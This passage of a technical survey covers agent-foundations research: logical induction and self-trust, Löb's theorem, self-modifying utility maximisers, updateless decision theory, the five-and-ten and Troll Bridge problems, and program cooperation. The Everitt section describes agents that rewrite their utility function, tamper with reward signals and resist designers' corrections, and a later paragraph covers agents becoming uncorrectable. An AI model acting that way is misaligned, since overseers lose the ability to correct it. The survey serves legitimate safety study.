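Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed point theorem. Suppose we raise each price by the number of shares the large trader would buy, lower it by the number it would sell, and keep it between 0 and 1. Since these numbers depend continuously on the prices, this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At these prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. Only finitely many sentences are involved on any day, and a small profit is acceptable, so the program can find suitable prices by trying one set of rational numbers after another.

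Without continuity, this would fail for the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader who buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above would make money at every price.

### Confidence in one's own axioms

A logical inductor comes to assign high probability to a limited form of PA's consistency. Let f be any computable function, and consider the statement "PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols". If PA is consistent, the probability the inductor assigns to this statement on day n approaches 1 as n increases, even when f grows so fast that checking all those proofs would take far longer than n days. The same is true for a stronger theory such as ZFC, if it is consistent.

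A logical inductor can also learn to reject inconsistent theories before anyone finds a contradiction. If an efficient program writes out a series of inconsistent theories, the price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long. Assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction would be enough for the previous result, but not for this one.

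A logical inductor's probability for "PA is consistent", which covers proofs of every length, does not approach 1. In the limit, every sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. No theorem of PA rules out the models in which some infinite "number" codes a proof of a contradiction. An agent can still add the consistency of PA as an axiom, because the conditional probabilities given a new axiom form a logical inductor for the larger theory. However, this works equally well for the false axiom that PA is inconsistent.

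### Knowledge of one's own prices

PA can describe the program that sets the prices, so the market also has shares in statements about prices. Suppose an efficient program can write out the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. If the price of φₙ on day n is between 60 and 70 cents, with some margin to spare, then the price that day of "φₙ costs between 60 and 70 cents today" is close to $1. If the price of φₙ is clearly outside this range, the price of the statement is close to $0. As n increases, both the margin and the error shrink to zero. This is similar to the 2013 reflection principle, but a program can compute these prices, and the agent knows them only approximately on any given day.

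One self-referential example is the sentence "this sentence's price on day n is below 80 cents", for each n. Its price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, because traders would buy at a noticeably lower price and sell at a noticeably higher one. The price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will be on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a conversation with a friend who can read your exact beliefs with a brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you are to assign less than 80% probability to this very claim at 10 o'clock tomorrow. As soon as you become confident either way, you have a reason to change your mind.

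### Trust in one's later prices

An agent deciding whether to think for longer, or to hand control to a copy that has done so, needs to know how far to trust its later beliefs. The probability a logical inductor assigns to a sentence now is approximately its current expected value for the probability it will assign later. If it considers it equally likely that it will assign φ a probability of 90% or 30% next year, it assigns φ about 60% now.

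This alone is not enough for trust. A random number generator that set next year's price to 90 or 30 cents would also have the right average, but the price would carry no information about φ. The self-trust theorem excludes this. Roughly, it states that

Pₙₒw(φ, given that Pₗₐₜₑᵣ(φ) > p) ≥ p

Even if the agent now considers φ unlikely, it gives φ a probability of at least about 95% conditional on later being more than 95% sure of it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe this as "strong trust in their own reasoning process" in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

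The exact theorem uses a gradual condition instead of a sharp one. Let w be a weight that is 0 if the later price is p or less, rises evenly above p, and reaches 1 at p + δ, where δ is a small number. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a later price of 50.1 cents has a weight of 0.1. If φ counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, and E stands for the agent's expected value on day n, the theorem is

E(φ × w) ≥ p × E(w)

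with an error that shrinks to zero as n increases, while δ may shrink too. The later price can be from any later day that is not too hard to compute, even one in the very distant future.

The sharp version would be false for the sentence "my later price is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, this sentence is certainly false, so an agent that conditions on such a price should not consider the sentence 50% likely. In the gradual version, φ × w is always 0 for this sentence, so the theorem implies only that E(w) is close to 0. The agent therefore expects the later price not to be noticeably above 50 cents.

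### Why self-trust does not contradict Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem rules out an agent that can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ" for every φ. The same argument does not rule out an agent that trusts its later probabilities. To see where it fails, replace "φ is provable" with "φ will later cost more than 95 cents", and let S be the sentence "if S will later cost more than 95 cents, then 1 + 1 = 3". Since 1 + 1 is not 3, S is equivalent to "S will later cost 95 cents or less".

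Suppose the agent had the sharp kind of trust. Given a later price above 95 cents, it would have to consider S at least 95% likely, but S is false in that case. The agent would therefore have to be practically certain that the later price won't be above 95 cents. That is what S states, so the agent would be practically certain of S and would expect S to cost more than 95 cents later, which is a contradiction. The reasoning closely follows Löb's argument.

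With gradual trust, the agent can conclude only that the later price of S won't be *noticeably* above 95 cents. The price might still be slightly above that, so the agent can't become certain of S, and the argument can't continue. Logic has no comparable way to block the argument, because a sentence either has a proof or has none.

Löb's theorem still holds for PA's proofs, and the price of "PA is consistent" does not approach $1. People proved the self-trust theorem about the market from outside it, assuming that PA is consistent.

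This kind of trust is still close to what the parent in the 2013 model lacked. If a copy has run the same program for longer and reports that an action is 97% likely to be safe, the parent can accept this without repeating the copy's reasoning or knowing in advance which action the copy would choose. But the theorem is only about beliefs. Whether an agent with such beliefs would choose to keep its own design also depends on how it makes decisions.

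### Limits of logical induction

The guarantees of logical induction hold only in the limit. We could replace the prices on the first trillion days with arbitrary numbers, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited amount of money in a trillion days. The self-trust theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the day when an agent must decide whether to build its first successor.

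There is also no general way to calculate how long one has to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any small number ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the prices after these days for smaller and smaller ε. If the sentence is not provable, its price has a limit below $1, so we would eventually find a price too low for a theorem. Since no program can decide provability, no such program exists.

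Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They give no figure for the running time, which depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices. The algorithm tries one set of prices after another and checks each set against every combination of true and false for the sentences involved. Each additional sentence doubles the number of combinations, so a few hundred sentences make far too many to check.

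Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small risks add up over a long series of changes, and this concern also still applies. The error in the self-trust theorem shrinks to zero, but the theorem doesn't bound the sum of the errors over an endless chain of successors.

### Estimates based on heuristic arguments

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a more direct way to make mathematical estimates. Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe something they can't prove, such as that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N, and this estimate grows without limit as N increases.

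Such an argument can be wrong. It also predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. A *heuristic estimator* would be an efficient program that takes a statement and any number of arguments, and outputs a best guess that further arguments can change. It would treat two quantities as independent until an argument showed how they are related.

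Christiano and colleagues suggest that an estimator of this kind might be able to trust itself in a way that a proof system can't. For instance, if it learned only that it would output 90% after considering some further arguments, it might output about 90% right away. Self-referential sentences also seem less of a problem here, because each estimate depends on a particular set of arguments. Take the sentence "with no arguments, you give me a probability below 30%". If the estimator outputs 30% with no arguments, the sentence is false. Given an argument that works through this calculation, the estimator can then lower its estimate to 0 without contradiction, since the sentence is only about the estimate it makes without arguments.

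So far this is only a hope, because nobody has found a suitable estimator. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, but they know of no estimator with all six. For example, the estimates should add up correctly, take proofs into account, and not change when someone repeats an argument or adds an irrelevant one.

A valid argument may make an estimate worse. In the twin prime example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime as a random number, which doubles the estimate. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5, 7 and so on then reduce it to about 1.3 times the original value. If that final figure is right, as mathematicians expect, the first correction alone makes the estimate worse. An estimator could still reasonably expect further arguments to improve its estimates on average.

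## Self-modification by agents that maximise expected utility

An agent that works with probabilities can compare the expected utility of building a successor with that of its other options, so it doesn't have to prove that the successor is safe. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 can prove that a contradiction has a probability below 95%. It can therefore also prove "if a contradiction is at least 95% probable, then it is true", because the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem held for "at least 95% probable", the agent would have to prove the contradiction.

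This removes an obstacle, but it doesn't show that such an agent would keep its decision rule. Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong gave no tiling result.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when a perfectly rational agent would change its own goals. In their model, the agent chooses at each step both an action and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, which counts γ times as much as the utility of the step before. With γ = 0.9, the most an agent can get in total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

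Everitt and colleagues compare three agents:

- The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
- The ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but it predicts the future as if it would always follow its current policy.
- The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and it correctly predicts that it will act on whatever policy it switches to.

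Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that it earns an average of 0.6 per step if it keeps playing properly, and that it would earn only 0.1 after the change because it would no longer care about winning. From the next step on, the agents value their options as follows:

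| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The ignorant agent might make the change by accident, since it sees no difference. The hedonistic agent wants to make it, and might afterwards care only about surviving so that it keeps getting a perfect score.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. Switching to a policy that would do worse after some possible observation would have lower expected utility than keeping the old policy, so an optimal agent would not switch. Hibbard (2011) had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* that, under some usual assumptions, agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. According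 to Everitt and colleagues, his result showed only that *some* optimal policy makes no modifications, whereas theirs covers all optimal policies.

The theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that sends it rewards, because this leaves its utility function unchanged. A realistic agent also protects any mistakes in its utility function, so it will resist designers who try to correct them. If the designers intended the function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent may turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop trying unfamiliar actions, since these usually have a lower expected utility.

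### Agents that are almost rational

The result assumes that the agent finds the exact optimum. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails for an agent that only comes close.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and each choice can fall short of the best by up to 0.01. At step 1, a loss at step 67 counts for 0.9⁶⁶ of its size, or slightly less than a thousandth. The agent may therefore adopt a policy that wastes everything from step 67 on, because a loss of 10 at that point looks like a loss of less than 0.01 now. An agent that couldn't modify itself would choose again at step 67 and come close to the best again. In general, the loss after t steps can be as large as

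0.01 / γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum of 10. It grows exponentially, and faster for agents that care less about the future.

Other imperfections don't build up like this. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01, it can lose at most 0.2, whether or not it can modify itself. The same holds for errors in its beliefs or discount factor, though the limits differ. The losses are limited because the agent never makes a change that looks worse by its own standards, and those standards are nearly right.

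These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect optimiser would do so badly. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent. But the results show that one can't treat a nearly rational agent as a perfectly rational one with a small error added.

### Tiling for logical inductors

Everitt's agent works out the best policy at the start, so it never has to judge reasoning it hasn't done yet. A logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proves them, is closer to an agent that has to keep reasoning. A restricted tiling result from 2018 applies to an agent that uses a logical inductor.

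On each turn, the agent estimates the utility of choosing 0 and of choosing 1, then takes the option with the higher estimate. Its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of choices, though later ones matter less and less. Suppose an efficient program B could make the next ten choices for the agent without looking at the environment or the agent's prices. Over time, the advantage the agent expects from handing control to B shrinks to zero or becomes negative, even relative to the utility still at stake. The same holds for any fixed number of turns.

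The proof extends the agent's trust in itself one turn at a time. It assumes that the agent eventually expects the same utility from "I take an action" as from the specific action it will take, even if B made some of the earlier choices.

The number of turns has to stay fixed because the agent's errors vanish only in the limit. If that number keeps growing, there may never be a time when all the errors are small. Similarly, a swimmer might be sure that steady swimming would get them to a distant island, yet stay ashore because they don't trust themselves to keep going at every stroke.

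The restriction on B is more serious. The agent can work out B's choices in advance, so it doesn't have to trust a program that knows more than it does. The agent also gets no feedback about rewrites it never makes, so a mistaken belief about one of them can last forever. Because the utility depends only on the choices, the agent can't properly represent an environment that predicts what it will do.

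*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a follow-up, tries to avoid some of these obstacles by having the agent look only one step ahead, choosing an action and a successor program at each step. Prediction causes less trouble because the agent works out what to expect *given that* it takes a certain action. In a game of Matching Pennies against a perfect predictor, an agent that recalculates what the other choice would have earned comes to value heads and tails at 0.5 each, but it values "I take an action" at 0 because it always loses. An agent that conditions on its own action values all three at 0.

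The follow-up also requires that the agent be able to copy other programs' moves. Suppose the environment rewards a dance that another program can perform, but the agent isn't sure of the steps. If the agent can compute that program's next move, it can make the same move without changing how it decides. Otherwise, it has a good reason to turn itself into the other program, even though the environment is fair.

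The argument fails if the agent sometimes explores by acting at random, but without exploration the agent has no sound basis for estimating the results of actions it never takes. A commenter objected to the assumption about trust in later estimates. The author replied that the assumption was needed only for statements already settled when those estimates are made, but later became less confident of this.

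### Updateless agents

In March 2025, Demski and colleagues presented a mathematical sketch of their tiling theorem for updateless decision theory (UDT). They chose UDT, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, because other expected utility maximisers can have an incentive to change their decision rule.

In the counterfactual mugging problem, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. After heads, an agent that updates on what it has seen refuses to pay, because it can now only lose $10. So before the flip, it would want to turn itself into an agent that pays. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) judges each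 response by its original beliefs, so it pays without having to modify itself.

There are two versions of UDT. UDT 1.1 chooses a response to every possible observation in a single calculation, by maximising

E(u, given that my policy is π)

where u is the utility and E is the expected value under the original beliefs. UDT 1.0 considers one observation o at a time and maximises

E(u, given that my response to o is a)

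In the formal model, some actions modify the agent by fixing how it will respond to certain observations. Each has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might take a soldering iron to its own circuits or only pretend to.

Tiling is easy to prove for UDT 1.1. If only outward behaviour affects utility, then for every policy that modifies the agent, there is an equally good policy that produces the same behaviour without modification. But this involves hardly any trust, since the agent has already made all its decisions in one enormous calculation.

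UDT 1.0 makes each decision only when it comes up, but it can fail to coordinate its own decisions. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it that this is the second time and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected payoff of $4 and pressing green only $2. So it presses red, even though it would do better with a modification that made it press green both times.

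Demski and colleagues prove a theorem by assuming that such cases never arise. They find this unsatisfying, since the agent then trusts its decisions only because we have assumed that it considers them good.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Their main theorem states that, under five assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never ranks an action that modifies it strictly above the best action that doesn't. One assumption, Limited Self-Modification, is that each modification fixes the agent's response to just one other observation and can't force further modifications. Suppose the agent has observed o and is considering a modification m that would make it respond to another observation, o′, with action b.

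1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, m is worth exactly as much as going through the same outward motions and responding to o′ with b anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a response to o, without self-modification, and a response to o′.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can replace the specific response to o′ with the description "whatever response the search for the best combination picks out", without lowering the expected utility.
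4. By Action Coordination, the agent would pick the same response if it considered o′ on its own.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will respond to o′ in this way, so the description adds nothing. So m is worth no more than the best response to o without self-modification.

The Limited Self-Modification assumption excludes most real changes to code. If the program in the chemical plant replaces the routine that estimates pressure, it may respond differently to many readings. Demski and colleagues think one can weaken the assumption considerably but not drop it, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

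Fine-Grained Fairness fails if somebody pays a bonus to programs that have rewritten themselves, since the modification then has a value apart from the behaviour it causes. The buttons violate Action Coordination, because red looks best when the agent considers one choice but green looks best when it considers both. Knowledge of Decision Procedure fails for an agent that assigns even a 1% probability to making a mistake in a later choice, and such an agent might reasonably prefer to settle its response now.

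Faith in Joint Argmax is the hardest assumption for an agent with limited computing power to meet. Suppose the program in the plant has a million possible valve settings and has so far evaluated only setting 4,721, which it expects to be worth $9. The best setting must then be worth at least $9. A logically omniscient agent, which knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, would take this into account. But a real agent's estimates may be inconsistent. It might value "whichever setting my calculation ranks highest" at only $6 and would then prefer to write 4,721 into its code.

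The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Under the 2013 reflection principle, a probability distribution can assign probabilities to statements about itself without contradiction, but no program can compute such a distribution.

### What is missing from the Vingean principle

The theorem follows the Vingean principle in one respect. The agent doesn't have to know what it will do at o′, only that its action will be the output of its decision rule. But it must either know how good that action will be or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and say it almost violates the principle.

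Since overestimates are allowed, an agent can also meet this assumption through overconfidence. The theorem shows that the agent expects no gain from changing its decision rule, but the rule may still be a bad one. The theorem also allows ties, so an agent that expects the same utility with and without some safeguard may remove it.

The model also can't represent a change that lets the agent think faster or more accurately, which is one of the main reasons for building a successor. In the model, a modification can only determine which action the agent takes in response to an observation.

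Demski and colleagues hope to replace the assumption of logical omniscience with logical induction. This is difficult because UDT relies on the agent's original beliefs, and the early prices of a logical inductor can be almost anything. They want an agent that uses what it has learned unless it has a good reason not to. In a version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, the agent first sees some practice flips. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Nobody has yet worked out how to extend this to what an agent learns by calculating.

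### Learning in place of omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed web document from 2026, tries to do without omniscience by letting the agent underestimate the value of its later choice by some amount ε. Because the proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, a modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The document then considers an agent that faces the same kind of choice repeatedly, and argues that its average error approaches zero as it learns.

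An agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making large errors. For example, it could make an error of 1 on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and none on the others. A guarantee that average error vanishes may therefore be acceptable for choices that the agent can repeat, but it is less reassuring for self-modification, where one bad change can be permanent.

The argument also needs the assumption that what the agent does after one observation is independent of what it does after another. Suppose action A earns 0.9 if the agent makes a good choice after the other observation and 0.2 if it makes a bad one, while action B earns 0.8 or 0.1. A is better in both cases. But if the agent believes that it makes the bad choice whenever it picks A and the good one whenever it picks B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. The document suggests that one can drop this assumption by settling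 for less than the best policy or by requiring the agent to explore.

### Improvements that make learning harder

An agent can also make a change that raises its utility now but leaves it less able to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study this risk in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*. Their agent can change its learning algorithm, the set of hypotheses it considers, its architecture, the computer it runs on, and its procedure for approving changes. Like a Gödel machine, it makes a change only after proving that the change raises its utility, but it counts only the immediate increase.

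Their condition for safe changes uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of hypotheses is. It is the largest number of examples that the hypotheses can divide into two classes in every possible way. Suppose each hypothesis has the form "the plant is safe below this temperature". These hypotheses can classify a single reading either way, but given two different readings, none of them classifies only the higher one as safe, so their VC dimension is 1. If a set is flexible enough to fit any pattern in the data, a good fit gives no reason to expect correct predictions about new cases.

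Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent is guaranteed to remain able to learn, whatever the source of its data, if and only if a single fixed limit applies to the VC dimension of every set of hypotheses it might come to use. If the agent's utility function rewards both a good fit and extra flexibility, the agent can keep approving changes until no such limit remains.

A proposed "Two-Gate" rule accepts a change only if it passes two tests. The new set of hypotheses must stay within a limit on flexibility that depends on the amount of training data. The error on separate validation data must also fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the most by which a measured error is likely to differ from the true one, and τ is the smallest improvement worth making. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by at least 5 points, for example from 20% to 15%. The true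 error has then probably fallen from at least 18% to at most 17%.

With high probability, every accepted change therefore makes the agent better at the task. The rule must also eventually stop accepting changes. If each one lowers the true error by at least 1 percentage point, the rule can accept at most 100.

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) reports an experiment on changes to the set of hypotheses. The Two-Gate rule accepted a few early changes and then stopped, and it had a lower error on test data than the policies based only on utility. Those policies kept making changes, and their predictions for new data got worse as their hypotheses became more complex.

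It isn't clear how much the condition restricts real systems. Any computer with a fixed amount of memory can store only finitely many hypotheses, so it always meets the condition, although the limit may be far too high to be useful. An agent that fails the condition loses a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but it may still learn from the data it actually gets. Large neural networks, for example, often predict well even when they are flexible enough to fit random labels. The theorems also assume independent examples from a source that never changes, whereas an agent's actions can affect what it sees next.

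The conflict between utility and learning arises partly because the agent considers only the immediate gain. Everitt's realistic agent counts all its future utility, so it would reject a change if the later loss in learning outweighed the immediate gain. But it would have to foresee that loss, and an agent with imperfect judgement might not.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper, applies the same idea to human oversight. Human feedback and written principles are also data that a system has to learn from. If a system becomes so flexible that a limited number of corrections no longer affects its behaviour in new cases, people lose the ability to correct it, even if it never resists them.

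## Proofs about what one's own program, or another's, will do

An agent choosing between actions has to work out what would happen if it took each one, including those it will reject. This is harder for an agent that knows its own source code, because the code determines what it will do. Once the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove any claim about what would follow if it did.

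### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. *Embedded Agency* describes the situation with two short programs. A is the agent, and U, the universe, outputs whatever amount A takes. Each program can refer to the other's code by the same method as a quine. A searches through proofs up to some maximum length for one of a statement of the form

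(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y)

where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes $5, since it has proved that this leads to the better result. Otherwise it takes $10.

Let P be the statement "(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0)". One would expect A to find no proof of P, but if it searches for long enough, it always finds one and takes $5.

1. Suppose PA proves P. Then A finds a proof and takes $5.
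2. U then outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. Since A takes $5, "A = 10" is false. A statement "if …, then …" is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. PA can go through lines 1 to 3 itself, so PA ⊢ □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

A therefore finds a proof that taking $10 would get it nothing, and takes $5. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. P is true, so PA has not proved anything false. But P is true only because A doesn't take the $10, and A doesn't take it because it has proved P. Thinking for longer does not help, since the proof remains valid.

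Line 1 moves from "PA proves P" to "A finds a proof". *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* suggests that the whole problem may come from confusing these two, since a particular search might miss a proof that exists. If the search is limited, the argument does need a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Such a version exists and applies to A if the limit is high enough.

A more serious complaint is that A treats the two bills differently, because $10 is its default and only a proof can make it take $5. *Embedded Agency* concedes this and considers an agent that looks for any proof about what the two actions lead to, then takes the better one. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because U is so simple that the correct values have a very short proof. But if we replace U with a complicated program that provably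 does the same thing, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. The expected utility of an action is an average over the cases in which the agent takes it. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, there are no such cases, and the calculation divides zero by zero. An agent that is uncertain what its hardware will do avoids the division by zero, but it can still judge an action badly. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to end badly because a damaged agent would do all sorts of harmful things, so it may keep going left without having learned anything about the path on the right.

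### Doing what one can prove one won't do

Benson-Tilsen (2014) credits Vladimir Slepnev with a precise model of an agent that chooses by proof. The agent lives in a known, deterministic universe and looks for proofs of "if I take action a, I get utility u". Once it has found such a proof for every action, it takes the action with the highest u. The agent avoids endless searches by using an oracle that determines whether any given program halts.

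The proposed fix for spurious proofs adds a step at the beginning. If the agent can prove that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. People call this the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other, because the agent threatens to make the conclusion of any such proof false.

In the two-bill problem, suppose PA proved "I don't take the $10". The rule would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved a false statement. If PA is sound, it therefore proves neither this nor "I don't take the $5". Suppose instead that PA proved the spurious statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing". From the code of U, PA also proves "if I take the $10, I get $10". Together these imply "I don't take the $10", which we have just ruled out. So the agent finds only the correct values and takes the $10.

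The agent never carries out the threat. It only has to be unable to prove in advance what it will do, so that taking either action remains consistent with PA.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem shows that agents protected from spurious proofs in this way can still choose badly. An agent wants to cross a bridge that a troll will blow up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion −10, and staying off the bridge 0.

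Suppose the agent looks for proofs about the value of each action, takes the action with the highest value it has proved, and stays off the bridge if there is a tie. It doesn't need the chicken rule to take the $10 in the earlier problem. It can easily prove that the $10 bill gets it $10, and a proof that the $5 bill gets it more would make it take that bill and get only $5, so a sound theory has no such proof. At the bridge, however, PA can go through this argument:

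1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent can easily prove that staying off the bridge is worth 0, so it crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing is worth 10.
3. PA therefore proves that crossing is worth both −10 and 10, and hence that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But the agent does cross, and PA can verify this from a record of its run. So PA is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
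5. In short, if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", this statement is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

The agent stays off the bridge. That is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. But it is strange that the agent is *certain* the bridge would explode, because PA is consistent, as far as anyone knows, and the agent's choice doesn't affect that.

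An agent that weighs risks also stays off the bridge. Suppose the agent maximises expected utility, is certain of everything PA proves, and follows a chicken rule, so it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and the agent crosses anyway. The expected utility of crossing would be −10, so the agent must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the bridge explodes. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, so the agent doesn't cross.

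The size of the loss makes no difference to this argument. The agent would refuse to cross even if an explosion cost it only a millionth of a dollar and crossing safely were worth $10. People dispute whether the argument also works for agents that aren't logically omniscient, because it requires the agent to prove things about how its own probabilities respond to proofs.

A chess player should find out where a move leads before rejecting it. Otherwise the player could reject a good move by thinking, "I would play that only if I had lost my mind, and then I would play the rest of the game badly too." One could defend the agent's decision to stay away by arguing that it would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, which would mean that it was inconsistent, but this defense has the same flaw.

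### Learning by trying

An agent could also learn the results of its actions by trying them. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes spurious beliefs in agents that use logical induction, where a trader cannot lose money by betting on the results of actions the agent never takes. It treats random exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule. The agent takes every action with some small probability, so it has data on each.

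Exploration doesn't get the agent across the bridge if the troll also counts randomness as a bad reason to cross. The agent might cross safely for a long time on the rounds when it isn't exploring, then find the proof from Löb's theorem and stop crossing. An agent that only learns from experience and never proves anything could keep crossing forever if it started with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing.

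Random trials can also mislead an agent without a troll. *Embedded Agency* imagines an agent applying for a job as a security guard to an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer might not foresee a random theft, or might not think a single odd theft worth punishing, so the agent could conclude from experience that stealing is worthwhile. But the interviewer would see a policy of stealing in the code and not hire the agent.

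### What it means to suppose that a program does something else

When people ask what would happen if the sun went out, they imagine a world with different facts but the same logic. But "Program A outputs 5" is a statement of arithmetic. If A actually outputs 10, PA refutes the statement, so it is false in every model of PA. Together with PA, the supposition that A outputs 5 then implies everything, including both "U = 5" and "U = 0". We would like a kind of "if" under which it implies "U = 5" but not "U = 0".

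Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions counterpossibles and argue that decision theory for agents that are part of their environment needs them. They discuss formalising them with proof search, as above, or with graphical models, in which one sets the agent's output by hand and recalculates everything that depends on it. The graphical approach requires deciding what depends on that output. If the universe contains a second copy of A, or a program that predicts A, that program's output should presumably change too. *Embedded Agency* suggests that an agent's control over other programs should decrease as they become less similar to it, but nobody knows how to calculate by how much.

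The answer seems obvious from outside because whoever writes down the five-and-ten problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and can run U with a different program in place of A. The agent has only a description of a complete universe that already contains its own code. People seem to choose correctly anyway. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might make the absurd prediction that they would have to be blind to take the $5, but they still take the $10. A formal agent can make an equally absurd prediction about taking the $10, and take the $5 because of it.

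Agents are unlikely to meet a troll that punishes bad reasoning, but Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that even a highly capable system could have stable errors of this general kind. These errors would rarely matter in ordinary situations, but an adversary could create a situation where they lead to obviously bad decisions. This is a hypothesis about what is possible. The paper also considers whether people could use such weaknesses to contain a dangerous system.

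### Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

The effect that costs A $5 can also benefit an agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so when the players meet only once, standard game theory predicts both will defect.

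Suppose now that each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. Running the opponent's code to predict its choice doesn't work if the opponent does the same, as in Matching Pennies.

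*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies the program FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, since it never cooperates with one that defects against it.

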